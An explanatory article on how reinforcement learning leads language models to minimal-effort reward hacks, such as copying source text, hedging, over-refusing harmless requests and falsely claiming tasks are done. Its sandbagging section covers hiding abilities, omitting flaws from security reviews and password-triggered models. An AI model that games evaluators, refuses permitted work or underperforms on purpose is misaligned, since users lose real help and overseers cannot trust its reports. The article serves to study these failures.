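# Minimal-effort strategies that satisfy evaluators: copying, hedging, refusal, deferral and unfinished work in trained language models

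## What a minimal-effort strategy is and why training finds it

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it further on judgements of its answers. This second round of training can produce minimal-effort strategies, which are response patterns that do little of the work a task needs but are still accepted by the grader, whether a person or a program. For example, a model asked to summarise an article may copy sentences from it, or a coding agent (a model that edits and runs software by itself) may stop halfway and report the job as done.

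### How an evaluator trains a policy

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing a response to each prompt. The evaluator is whatever scores the responses. In each of many thousands of training steps, the policy produces some responses, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score is the algorithm's only measure of quality, so training treats two responses with the same score as equally good, even if one took much more work.

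For open-ended tasks the obvious evaluator is a person, but human raters are slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore puts a statistical model of their choices in their place. In the standard recipe, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out, developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people have written as demonstrations. Then they show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a reward model, which gives every response a number *r* such that

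P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that raters should prefer A about 88% of the time. Last, the developers train the policy to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model produced by the first step, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because reward models have weaknesses, and a policy that drifts far tends to exploit them.

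Liu and colleagues use one real comparison throughout their survey, in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer. That answer was better informed, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the comparison records only that the rater preferred it, not why. If caution and correctness go together across thousands of pairs, the reward model will give credit for caution too, and a policy can then earn that credit with a cautious answer that doesn't name the president.

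Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Developers also use judge models, which are language models prompted to grade another model's response, often against a reference answer or a list of criteria. For code and mathematics, the evaluator may be a set of tests or a program that checks the final answer.

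*Reward hacking* means scoring well with the evaluator without doing what the task was meant to require. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes it from specification gaming, a broader term for any case where a system meets an objective as literally stated but not its purpose. In reward hacking, the system exploits the way its performance is measured. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to compression. People want many things from an answer, but the evaluator reduces them to a single score, so very different behaviours end up with the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may both get full marks. Minimal-effort strategies are the reward hacks that take little effort, unlike elaborate ones such as rewriting the tests that a program must pass.

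### What effort means for a system that does not tire

Effort here means task-specific computation, such as reading a particular contract or checking a particular step. Token count is a poor measure of it, although several commercial models have an "effort" setting that governs how many tokens they use for reasoning. A low-effort answer can be very long: a page of general remarks about contract law takes hundreds of tokens, and almost none of them need to depend on the contract in question. Wang and colleagues make the related point that surface features such as verbosity and deferential formatting are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts probability towards them.

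Effort can also mean accepting the risk of visible failure. A model that names one cause for a fault can be plainly wrong. If it instead lists six possible causes and recommends further investigation, the evaluator has very little to mark down, even if the answer took just as much computation to write.

In a third sense, a minimal-effort strategy is one close to what the model did before this round of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and compared reinforcement learning that rewarded only success with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model less, even without a KL penalty. This is because it samples the model's own outputs and reweights them, so it works with what the model already produces. When many solutions earn the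 same reward, it tends towards the one nearest the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues were studying why models forget old skills, and did not test shortcuts. But if copying a paragraph and composing one earn equal scores, the same bias should favour whichever the starting model already does more readily.

Finally, a developer may explicitly penalize length. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that penalties for overlong answers have taught models a rule of thumb, which is to stop once an answer is sufficient. This is a conjecture about how developers trained the models, and the paper did not test it.

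People do something similar. In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued that answering a survey question well can take real mental work, and that some respondents settle for a satisfactory answer instead, which is called satisficing. They cut short the search of their memory or, in the stronger form, skip it entirely. They may pick the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, give quite different things the same rating, or say "don't know". Several of these behaviours have close counterparts in language models, but the cause is different. Krosnick's respondents are saving themselves effort, whereas a policy has no effort to save and learns the low-effort answer because the evaluator accepted it. The theory may fit the raters better than the models, since someone comparing two long responses late in a shift is in much the same position as a survey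 respondent.

### When a hedge beats an attempt

A small invented example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a policy can either attempt a question or hedge, that is, qualify its answer so heavily that it commits to nothing. The evaluator accepts a right attempt 95% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, since some errors slip past. It accepts a hedge 60% of the time. If the policy's chance of being right is *p*, an attempt succeeds with probability

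0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.

Trying to answer has a higher expected reward than the 0.60 for hedging only when *p*, the probability of being correct, exceeds 0.50/0.85, or about 59%. A policy that would be right half the time has an expected reward of 0.525 if it tries, so it scores higher by hedging, and the user loses an answer that had an even chance of being correct.

In general, the threshold is (h − w)/(r − w), where *r*, *w* and *h* are the evaluator's acceptance rates for right attempts, wrong attempts and hedges. A more careful evaluator changes the threshold, but not always in the desired direction.

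| Evaluator | Accepts right attempt | Accepts wrong attempt | Accepts hedge | Attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 10% | 60% | 59% |
| Stricter on hedges | 95% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Stricter on errors only | 95% | 2% | 60% | 62% |
| Stricter on both | 95% | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Misses more right answers | 75% | 10% | 60% | 77% |

In the third row, the evaluator catches more mistakes but is as lenient as before towards answers that say nothing, which makes hedging slightly more attractive. Most of the improvement comes from checking whether the response answered the question at all. A length penalty can undo some of that improvement. If the penalty is 0.05 larger for an attempt than for a hedge, the original threshold rises from 59% to about 65%.

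The example also shows why extra skill may go unrewarded. Increasing the chance of being right from 30% to 50% helps the user and raises the value of an attempt from 0.355 to 0.525, but the hedge still has a higher value.

### How training arrives at the cheap answer

For this to happen, the policy has to produce the low-effort response occasionally and the evaluator has to accept it, but the policy doesn't have to work out the threshold.

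Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned that idea into a prediction. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge model as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 known patterns that contain no mathematics, such as a lone opening brace or a bare statement that the answer is correct. Before training, they measured how often the starting policy produced each pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied these two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*. With 256 responses in each training step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time receives about six rewards per step.

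Across 36 runs with seven judges, the policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Knowing a judge's flaws is therefore not enough to tell which ones matter, because a flaw earns no reward if the policy never produces an output that triggers it.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight tries. The training method, GRPO, scores each response against the policy's other responses to the same prompt. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on the hard ones. In the hedging example, difficulty likewise determines whether a hedge that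 is accepted 60% of the time scores above average. A policy that is right 90% of the time gets about 87% of its attempts accepted, so the hedge scores below average. When the policy is right only 30% of the time, about 36% of its attempts are accepted, and the same hedge scores well above average.

A large caveat is that Lyu and colleagues first had to plant the patterns in the model's fine-tuning data. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the control runs without planting showed no exploitation. In the main runs, the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. A follow-up planted just two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure still predicted which would take hold first in all six runs. All of these results come from one small model on one kind of problem. However, language models already write disclaimers such as "it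 depends on your circumstances" without any planting, while lone braces are an odd thing for them to write. If exposure is what counts, everyday evasions start with an advantage that the planted strings lacked.

### Brevity, abstention and sandbagging

A short answer may be the right length. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared models at different effort settings on tasks that they solved at every setting. Higher effort used far more tokens on these tasks without improving success, so stopping early there is good judgement. Brevity becomes a minimal-effort strategy when the missing work would have changed what the user got, and nobody can tell from the word count whether it would have.

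Honest abstention, openly declining to answer, also differs from hedging. A user who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, and an evaluator can score that response separately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows how that score affects when a model should answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess always does at least as well as an abstention, so the best policy never abstains. If each mistake instead loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes this threshold 50%, and a penalty of 9 points makes it 90%. This is the same threshold as in hedging, except that the developer has chosen it and can state it in the prompt. Abstention can also be a minimal-effort strategy, when the model could have answered with a chance of being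 right well above the threshold.

Sandbagging is the hardest of the three to tell apart from a minimal-effort strategy, because the output can be identical. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it as deliberate underperformance and distinguishes two cases. A model may hide a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions on its deployment, or it may hold back on work that matters for safety, such as by leaving the hard-to-find flaws out of a security review. A policy that had merely learned that evaluators accept reviews listing only the easy flaws would produce the same review. The evaluator's acceptance fully explains a minimal-effort strategy, while sandbagging in the strict sense serves some further aim. Even research on sandbagging may use models that lack such an aim. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the red team could train models directly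 to do badly unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password, and the paper calls such models an imperfect proxy.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes deceptive sandbagging as intentionally giving a lower-quality response "while implying that this is the best it can do". It also objects to wishy-washy answers when caution isn't needed, unnecessary caveats, and watered-down help without an explanation, all of which a model can produce without a hidden purpose. Anthropic also separates sandbagging from other low-effort behavior in its testing. For Mythos 5.1, it reported that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging, but only that the model was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task.

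## Summaries that copied their source

In 2019 OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that human raters would prefer, and the model learned to copy sentences from the source text. This is one of the best-documented minimal-effort strategies. The researchers published the raters' instructions and their own doubts about the raters, and a year later several of them tried again with different raters and a different procedure.

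### The 2019 experiment

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, small by current standards, to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Both collections come with summaries written by people, known as reference summaries. On Reddit, these are the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") lines that posters add themselves.

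For each text, a labeler working through Scale AI picked the best of four candidate summaries. The main models used 60,000 of these choices. The researchers collected them online, so labelers kept judging new summaries from the policy as it changed, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times during training. A reward model that had only seen GPT-2's original summaries might have failed on those of a much-changed policy. However, online collection required labels within about 30 minutes, and the researchers often noticed a drop in label quality only after a training run had ended.

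The labelers' instructions were short and did not mention copying. They said that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the text or, for news, quotations that don't appear there word for word.

The table gives the share of summary sentences that appear verbatim in the source. It also gives the number of summaries that contained only supported statements, out of 30 that the researchers checked themselves. "Supervised" means fine-tuned on the reference summaries.

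| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 + human feedback | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised + human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The copying was selective. The model trained on feedback alone began 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but cautioned against concluding much from this. The original GPT-2 also skipped preambles, so the reward model may have rewarded only copying.

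Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But even after 60,000 human judgements, the model lost to lead-3, a baseline that takes the first three sentences of the text. Labelers preferred lead-3 by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

### Accuracy or a quick check?

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy, and most of the original GPT-2's summaries contained unsupported statements. When GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, the sentence was usually true, so labelers preferred that summary and training made copying more frequent. If this explanation is right, the labelers followed their instructions, which didn't tell them to penalize copying.

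That does not explain why labelers preferred copies to the references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Another explanation is that copies were easier to evaluate, since checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than judging whether it captures the point. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that labelers wanted to work as quickly as possible and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Krosnick described this kind of satisficing in survey respondents, and here the policy learned it from the labelers' choices.

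The rule is an inference from the labelers' choices, since nobody watched them work. The agreement rates offer some further support for it. Two people picking the best of four Reddit summaries at random would agree 25% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two labelers 46%, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. That pattern would make sense if the labelers shared a standard of their own. However, the margins of error are up to five points, so the gap between 46% and 38% is suggestive at best.

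### Closer work with labelers

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the mismatch. They replaced online collection with alternating rounds of gathering large batches of comparisons and retraining. Labelers went through paid training in which they compared their choices with the researchers', and later got regular feedback, a shared chat room and occasional video calls. Labelers also wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, which exposes sentences that make no sense out of context. The new instructions put "essence" first, ahead of clarity and accuracy. OpenAI's post about the project added that it paid about 80 contractors by the hour rather than by the summary, which removes one reason to rush.

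Agreement between labelers and researchers improved a great deal. They agreed on 77% of summary pairs, where chance would give 50%, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Labelers preferred the summaries of the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model to the Reddit references about 70% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues then checked whether the model had merely learned another superficial feature. Length was the most likely candidate, since labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models had drifted to the longest length allowed. The researchers used logistic regression to predict the labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, the preference for the model fell from 70% to 65%, so length explained some of the model's success but not most of it.

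"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" measures copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also occur in the source in the same order. Training on human feedback lowered this share slightly in the larger model, from 48.9% to 46.0%, and raised it in a smaller one, from 49.0% to 53.3%. Neither change resembles the 2019 collapse into copying. When choosing between two summaries, labelers picked the one that copied more 58% of the time, and the researchers did so 62% of the time. The researchers had no quota to meet and knew exactly what they wanted, so a mild preference for copied text is not in itself a sign of careless rating.

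Too much changed at once to tell whether better labeling stopped the copying. The new models were also larger, and they started from a supervised model, whereas the 2019 models that copied started from raw GPT-2. In the 2019 table, starting from a supervised model was enough to reduce copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%, even with the old labelers and instructions.

It is less clear why the supervised model ended up copying far fewer Reddit and news sentences than raw GPT-2 after training on feedback. Lyu and colleagues' idea of exposure, under which training finds the accepted exploits that the starting policy already produces often, does not explain it, because before the feedback began the supervised model copied about as many Reddit sentences as GPT-2 and twice as many news sentences. Perhaps its own sentences were good enough to compete with copies. That fits the news results, where 19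 of its 30 summaries were accurate, compared with six of GPT-2's, but not the Reddit results, where only eight of its summaries were accurate.

The supervised start also did not improve the evaluator. The 2019 labelers still preferred the pure copier to the less extractive model by 80% to 20% on Reddit. The best evidence that the 2020 labelers judged differently is that simple copying baselines did poorly on Reddit that year, whereas the 2019 labelers chose lead-3, one such baseline, over the Reddit references 97% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out low-quality references, but filtering alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Closer work with labelers probably did produce a better evaluator, but neither experiment can show whether that was needed to stop the copying, since nobody trained the 2020 models on 2019-style labels.

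### Measuring how much a summary copies

The two experiments measured copying differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Counting only whole copied sentences misses a sentence with one word changed. Counting shared word pairs catches that sentence, but also includes a lot of ordinary phrasing that the texts have in common.

The usual measures today come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million articles with summaries by the writers and editors of 38 publications. A program goes through the summary from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest run of words that also appears somewhere in the article, marks that run as a fragment and moves on. With |S| for the number of words in the summary and |f| for the number in a fragment,

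coverage = (sum of |f| over all fragments) / |S|

density = (sum of |f|² over all fragments) / |S|.

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to some fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with 0 for new words, and the squaring makes long runs count for more. Take a 20-word summary in which every word comes from the article:

| How the 20 words were copied | Coverage | Density |
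|---|---|---|
| One piece of 20 words | 20/20 = 1 | 400/20 = 20 |
| Four separate pieces of 5 words | 20/20 = 1 | (4 × 25)/20 = 5 |
| Twenty separate single words | 20/20 = 1 | (20 × 1)/20 = 1 |

Coverage is the same in all three rows, though the first summary is a quotation and the last may be a new sentence. Single words count as fragments, so common words like "the" raise coverage in almost any summary. A summary with high coverage and low density can also be wrong, because words from an article can be rearranged into a claim that isn't in the article. High density is a better sign than high coverage that a model has copied whole passages.

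### Why rewards for faithfulness favour copying

Researchers call a summary faithful if the source supports everything in it. They call it extractive if it mostly reuses the source's wording, and abstractive if it mostly uses new wording. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a way to test summaries by asking questions about them, found that models made factual errors more often as their sentences became more abstractive.

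A rise in faithfulness is hard to interpret, since a model can become more faithful just by copying more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) controlled for this by sorting the training examples for a headline-writing task into four groups by coverage and training one model on each group. Nothing in the training was aimed at faithfulness. They then paid people to judge the output on 200 articles. The most abstractive model had 50% coverage and 72% faithfulness, and the most extractive had 87% coverage and 89% faithfulness. The curve through the four models' results shows how much faithfulness copying alone can produce. A method has improved what the paper calls *effective faithfulness* only if it lies above that curve.

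Two published methods for making summaries more faithful gave no improvement beyond what extra copying could explain. One of them, loss truncation, drops the training examples a model finds hardest to predict. It raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage, the share of a summary's words that appear in the source, from 76% to nearly 80%. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring control models gives an expected faithfulness of about 87.8% at that coverage, slightly higher than loss truncation achieved.

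The trade-off is not inevitable, however. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to pick the most abstractive faithful headline from the four models' outputs, they got 98% faithfulness at only 64% coverage. The models had already produced good abstractive headlines, and the difficulty was in recognising them. An automatic selector achieved part of this gain, reaching 84.2% faithfulness at 65% coverage, roughly 2.5 points above the trade-off curve.

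Today's much stronger models have not made the problem go away. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), extractive summaries still had the highest faithfulness scores, while abstractive ones were closer to the reference answers. The clearest recent evidence comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, who studied models that answer questions at length from retrieved passages. The usual faithfulness reward in this setting is the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model finds supported by the passages. If *ρ* is the share of sentences that the policy copies, and *s_c* and *s_a* are the support rates of copied sentences and of those it writes itself, then

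reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

Copied sentences are almost guaranteed to be supported, so the term in brackets is positive and the reward rises with each sentence the policy copies instead of writing. In one set of human-labelled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. At those rates, a policy that increases its copying from 40% to 90% of its sentences raises its reward from about 0.92 to 0.97, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

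Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on this reward and tried two standard defences: the KL penalty and subtracting points for copying. In the table, copy share is the percentage of an answer's words that were copied verbatim in runs of at least five words. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

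| Training | Copy share | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Contains the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| Faithfulness reward | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| + KL penalty | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| + copy penalty | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

With the plain reward, the policy copied its source and wrote almost nothing of its own. Its reward rose from 87 to 99 out of 100 while its answers got much worse. Penalizing one low-effort strategy leaves the reward for the others in place. Each defence held copying down, but the policy shifted to emptier sentences and refusals, which the checker couldn't fault either.

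Their remedy gives a sentence credit only if less than half of it is copied, the passages support it, and the question alone doesn't. Training also compares each sentence with the other sentences sampled for the same question, so that a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five collections of questions, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences of this kind rose by a median of 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals all fell below their starting levels in every setting. However, the copying test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase passes as original writing. Because the reward gives no credit for declining, the trained models also refused less often when the passages held no answer and refusing would have been better.

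### When copying is the right summary

Copying is often acceptable in a summary. The professionals who wrote the Newsroom summaries ranged from those who copied heavily to those who hardly reused a phrase. *BLooP* (2026) describes a summarisation method designed to allow more copying in exchange for faithfulness, and human evaluators found no loss of readability.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to copy from their source. They have medicine in mind, because a patient reading about a rare disease can't tell a sound paraphrase from a subtly wrong one but can look up a quoted sentence. Their version of Llama-3-8B, trained on 365 examples, scored 92.8% on FaithEval, which tests whether models stick to the passage they are given. The best rival method scored 80.2%. However, the passages in this test contradict well-known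 facts, so a high score means the model follows its source even when the source is wrong. This is desirable in a summary, but not necessarily in an answer to a medical question.

Copying also works well on news articles, which tend to put the main facts first. Stiennon and colleagues found that even their own carefully trained labelers preferred lead-3 to the news references, rating it 6.2 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale. To make sure this wasn't an error, they examined 143 cases, including 20 in which labelers had preferred lead-3 by three points or more. In 13 of those 20 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were originally highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. This weakens part of the case against the 2019 labelers, whose preference for lead-3 on news may have been mostly sound.

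One of these articles was about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots to draw visitors to an event in London. The reference summary explained that the robots were made of old car parts and came from an artist's show, but left out the company and the event. The summary scored 3 out of 7, while the article's first three sentences scored 7.

Copying the opening sentences fails on Reddit, because people begin with background. In one post, a woman with two jobs had forgotten to give one employer her schedule for the other and wanted to know how to make amends. The first two sentences give her age, her boss's age and how long she has had each job. As a summary, they scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy but 3 overall.

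## Refusals and evasions that raters preferred

A refusal takes even less work than a copied summary. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that their training had rewarded refusals. They were training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and some early versions gave stock replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, these versions told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

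### How harmlessness ratings rewarded "I can't answer that"

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) collected two sets of comparisons, mostly using models with 52 billion parameters. For the first set, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response. The reward model learned to score that response lower.

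A reply like "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so it probably scores close to the maximum on a red-teaming prompt. To earn that score, the policy only has to recognise that a request looks harmful, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The scores during training fit this explanation, since the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top end of the range found in the human comparisons while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the normal range. The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings also conflicted, as a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting the other.

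Bai and colleagues had hoped to train a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But workers picked the more harmful response at every turn and the conversation continued from there, so after the first turn the model had almost no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The researchers had tried asking for the less harmful response in early trials, but this confused workers who were also trying to provoke harm.

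The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. Refusals then scored well less often overall, but they still scored just as well on red-teaming prompts.

### Explaining the objection instead

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) said plainly that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. Its new method used no human ratings of harm. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered red-teaming prompts, criticised its own answers according to a written principle, and rewrote them. For example, it first gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store, then rewrote its answer to advise against theft and suggest food banks for someone who couldn't afford groceries. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on such rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers.

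In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses using one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The researchers combined its 182,831 judgements with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness to train a reward model, which they then used for reinforcement learning. They describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive", but give no rate. When someone asked for the best career path for a woman, the older assistant replied that it was unable to respond. The new one answered with fairly generic advice to follow her interests and skills and look for flexible work.

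None of the 16 principles in the second stage mentions evasion, although a few warn against preachy or accusatory replies. The first stage probably prevented much of the evasion. Its rewritten answers were rarely evasive, so the policy began reinforcement learning with little tendency to evade questions. Flat refusals had low exposure, in Lyu and colleagues' terms.

The researchers also changed the instructions for the crowdworkers who compared the finished models, telling them to prefer the response that explained its objections if two were equally harmless. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the older kind of assistant had learned from ratings that favoured evasion, and workers now marked it down for that. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness, but its responses kept getting less harmful on a separate measure.

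With too much training, the new method also produced a model that gave stock replies, answering most red-teaming prompts with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", even when asked whether one race is superior to others. Rewording the principles and making the feedback model's judgements less extreme seemed to help.

### When refusing scores higher than answering

Evasion can also pay when raters are perfectly accurate. Suppose that one request in ten is harmful, that answering a harmful request costs 10 points, that answering a harmless one earns 1, and that refusing earns 0. If the policy can't tell which requests are harmful, the expected reward for answering is

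0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1.

Refusing is slightly better, even though 90% of the requests are harmless. With these numbers, answering is better only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The incentive weakens as the policy gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, if the policy refuses the ones it flags as harmful and answers the rest.

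| What the policy flags | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Everything | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% of harmful, 40% of harmless | 36 | 4 | 14 |
| 90% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 9 | 1 | 71 |
| Exactly the harmful ones | 0 | 0 | 90 |

A policy that can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even weakly, does better if it doesn't refuse everything. In the fourth row, only one of the 82 unflagged requests is harmful, so the policy has no reason to refuse them. But to learn the distinction, it needs practice on harmless requests that look dangerous. If nearly all the sensitive prompts in training come from people trying to cause trouble, a policy can do well by treating every sensitive subject as a warning sign.

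### Models that learned to over-refuse

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) shows the effects of uneven rewards. The researchers trained several sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes images and text, on questions about pictures. A program looked for phrases such as "I cannot" to decide whether a response was a refusal, then scored it according to the request's label.

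| Request | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

If a request is either risky or harmless, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering once the chance that it is risky exceeds one third. The main training set had 415 harmless requests and 234 risky ones, so 36% were risky, and a policy that couldn't tell them apart would score slightly higher by refusing them all. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word. If a typical answer had 100 words and a refusal had 10, this would lower the threshold from 33% to 23%. For ambiguous requests, refusing always earned a higher reward than answering.

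Yao and colleagues compared this with a second reward that added up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer. A larger model judged the results and counted a response as reward hacking if it refused unnecessarily, gave a stock refusal or ignored the question. These rates therefore cover more than over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests).

| Model size (parameters) | Hacking, first reward | Hacking, with reference answer |
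|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The second reward also changed the points for refusing and answering, but the break-even point between them rose only from 33% to 36%, so the reference answers probably explain most of the improvement. A stock refusal shares few words with a helpful answer to a harmless question, so it now misses points that a real attempt would earn. For risky requests, the reference was a short refusal, so refusing still scored well.

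Larger models hacked less under both rewards, as one would expect if they are better at telling requests apart. But under the first reward, the judge still rated 55% of the largest model's responses below those of the same model before reinforcement learning, compared with 26% under the second. Adding ambiguous requests raised the smallest model's hacking rate under the first reward from 42.6% to 48.1%.

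The first reward was deliberately lopsided, and the study covers only one family of models, with another model as the judge. Its rates are therefore weak evidence of how often commercial assistants over-refuse, but they do show that the incentive in the reward arithmetic is strong enough to change what a model learns.

### Rewarding the part that is safe to answer

Many risky requests have a part that a model can answer safely. OpenAI built its *safe-completions* training on this idea and used it for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the flaw in the older approach, which trained models to answer or refuse based on the request. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused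 the one that sounded a little more suspicious. It had learned to react to a request's wording instead of the danger of answering it.

Safe-completion training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by pointing to a safer way of reaching the same goal. Suppose that a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a general overview 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The refusal is perfectly safe and still earns very little.

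However, a product can't fall below zero, so an unsafe answer loses only the reward it might have earned. If the safety grader would give the detailed answer full marks 70% of the time and zero otherwise, that answer's expected reward is 0.7, which is more than the policy would earn by giving the overview. The method therefore depends on a grader that reliably recognises dangerous detail.

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues built two models that differed only in that method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. For 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people reviewed each pair of responses without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

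| Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

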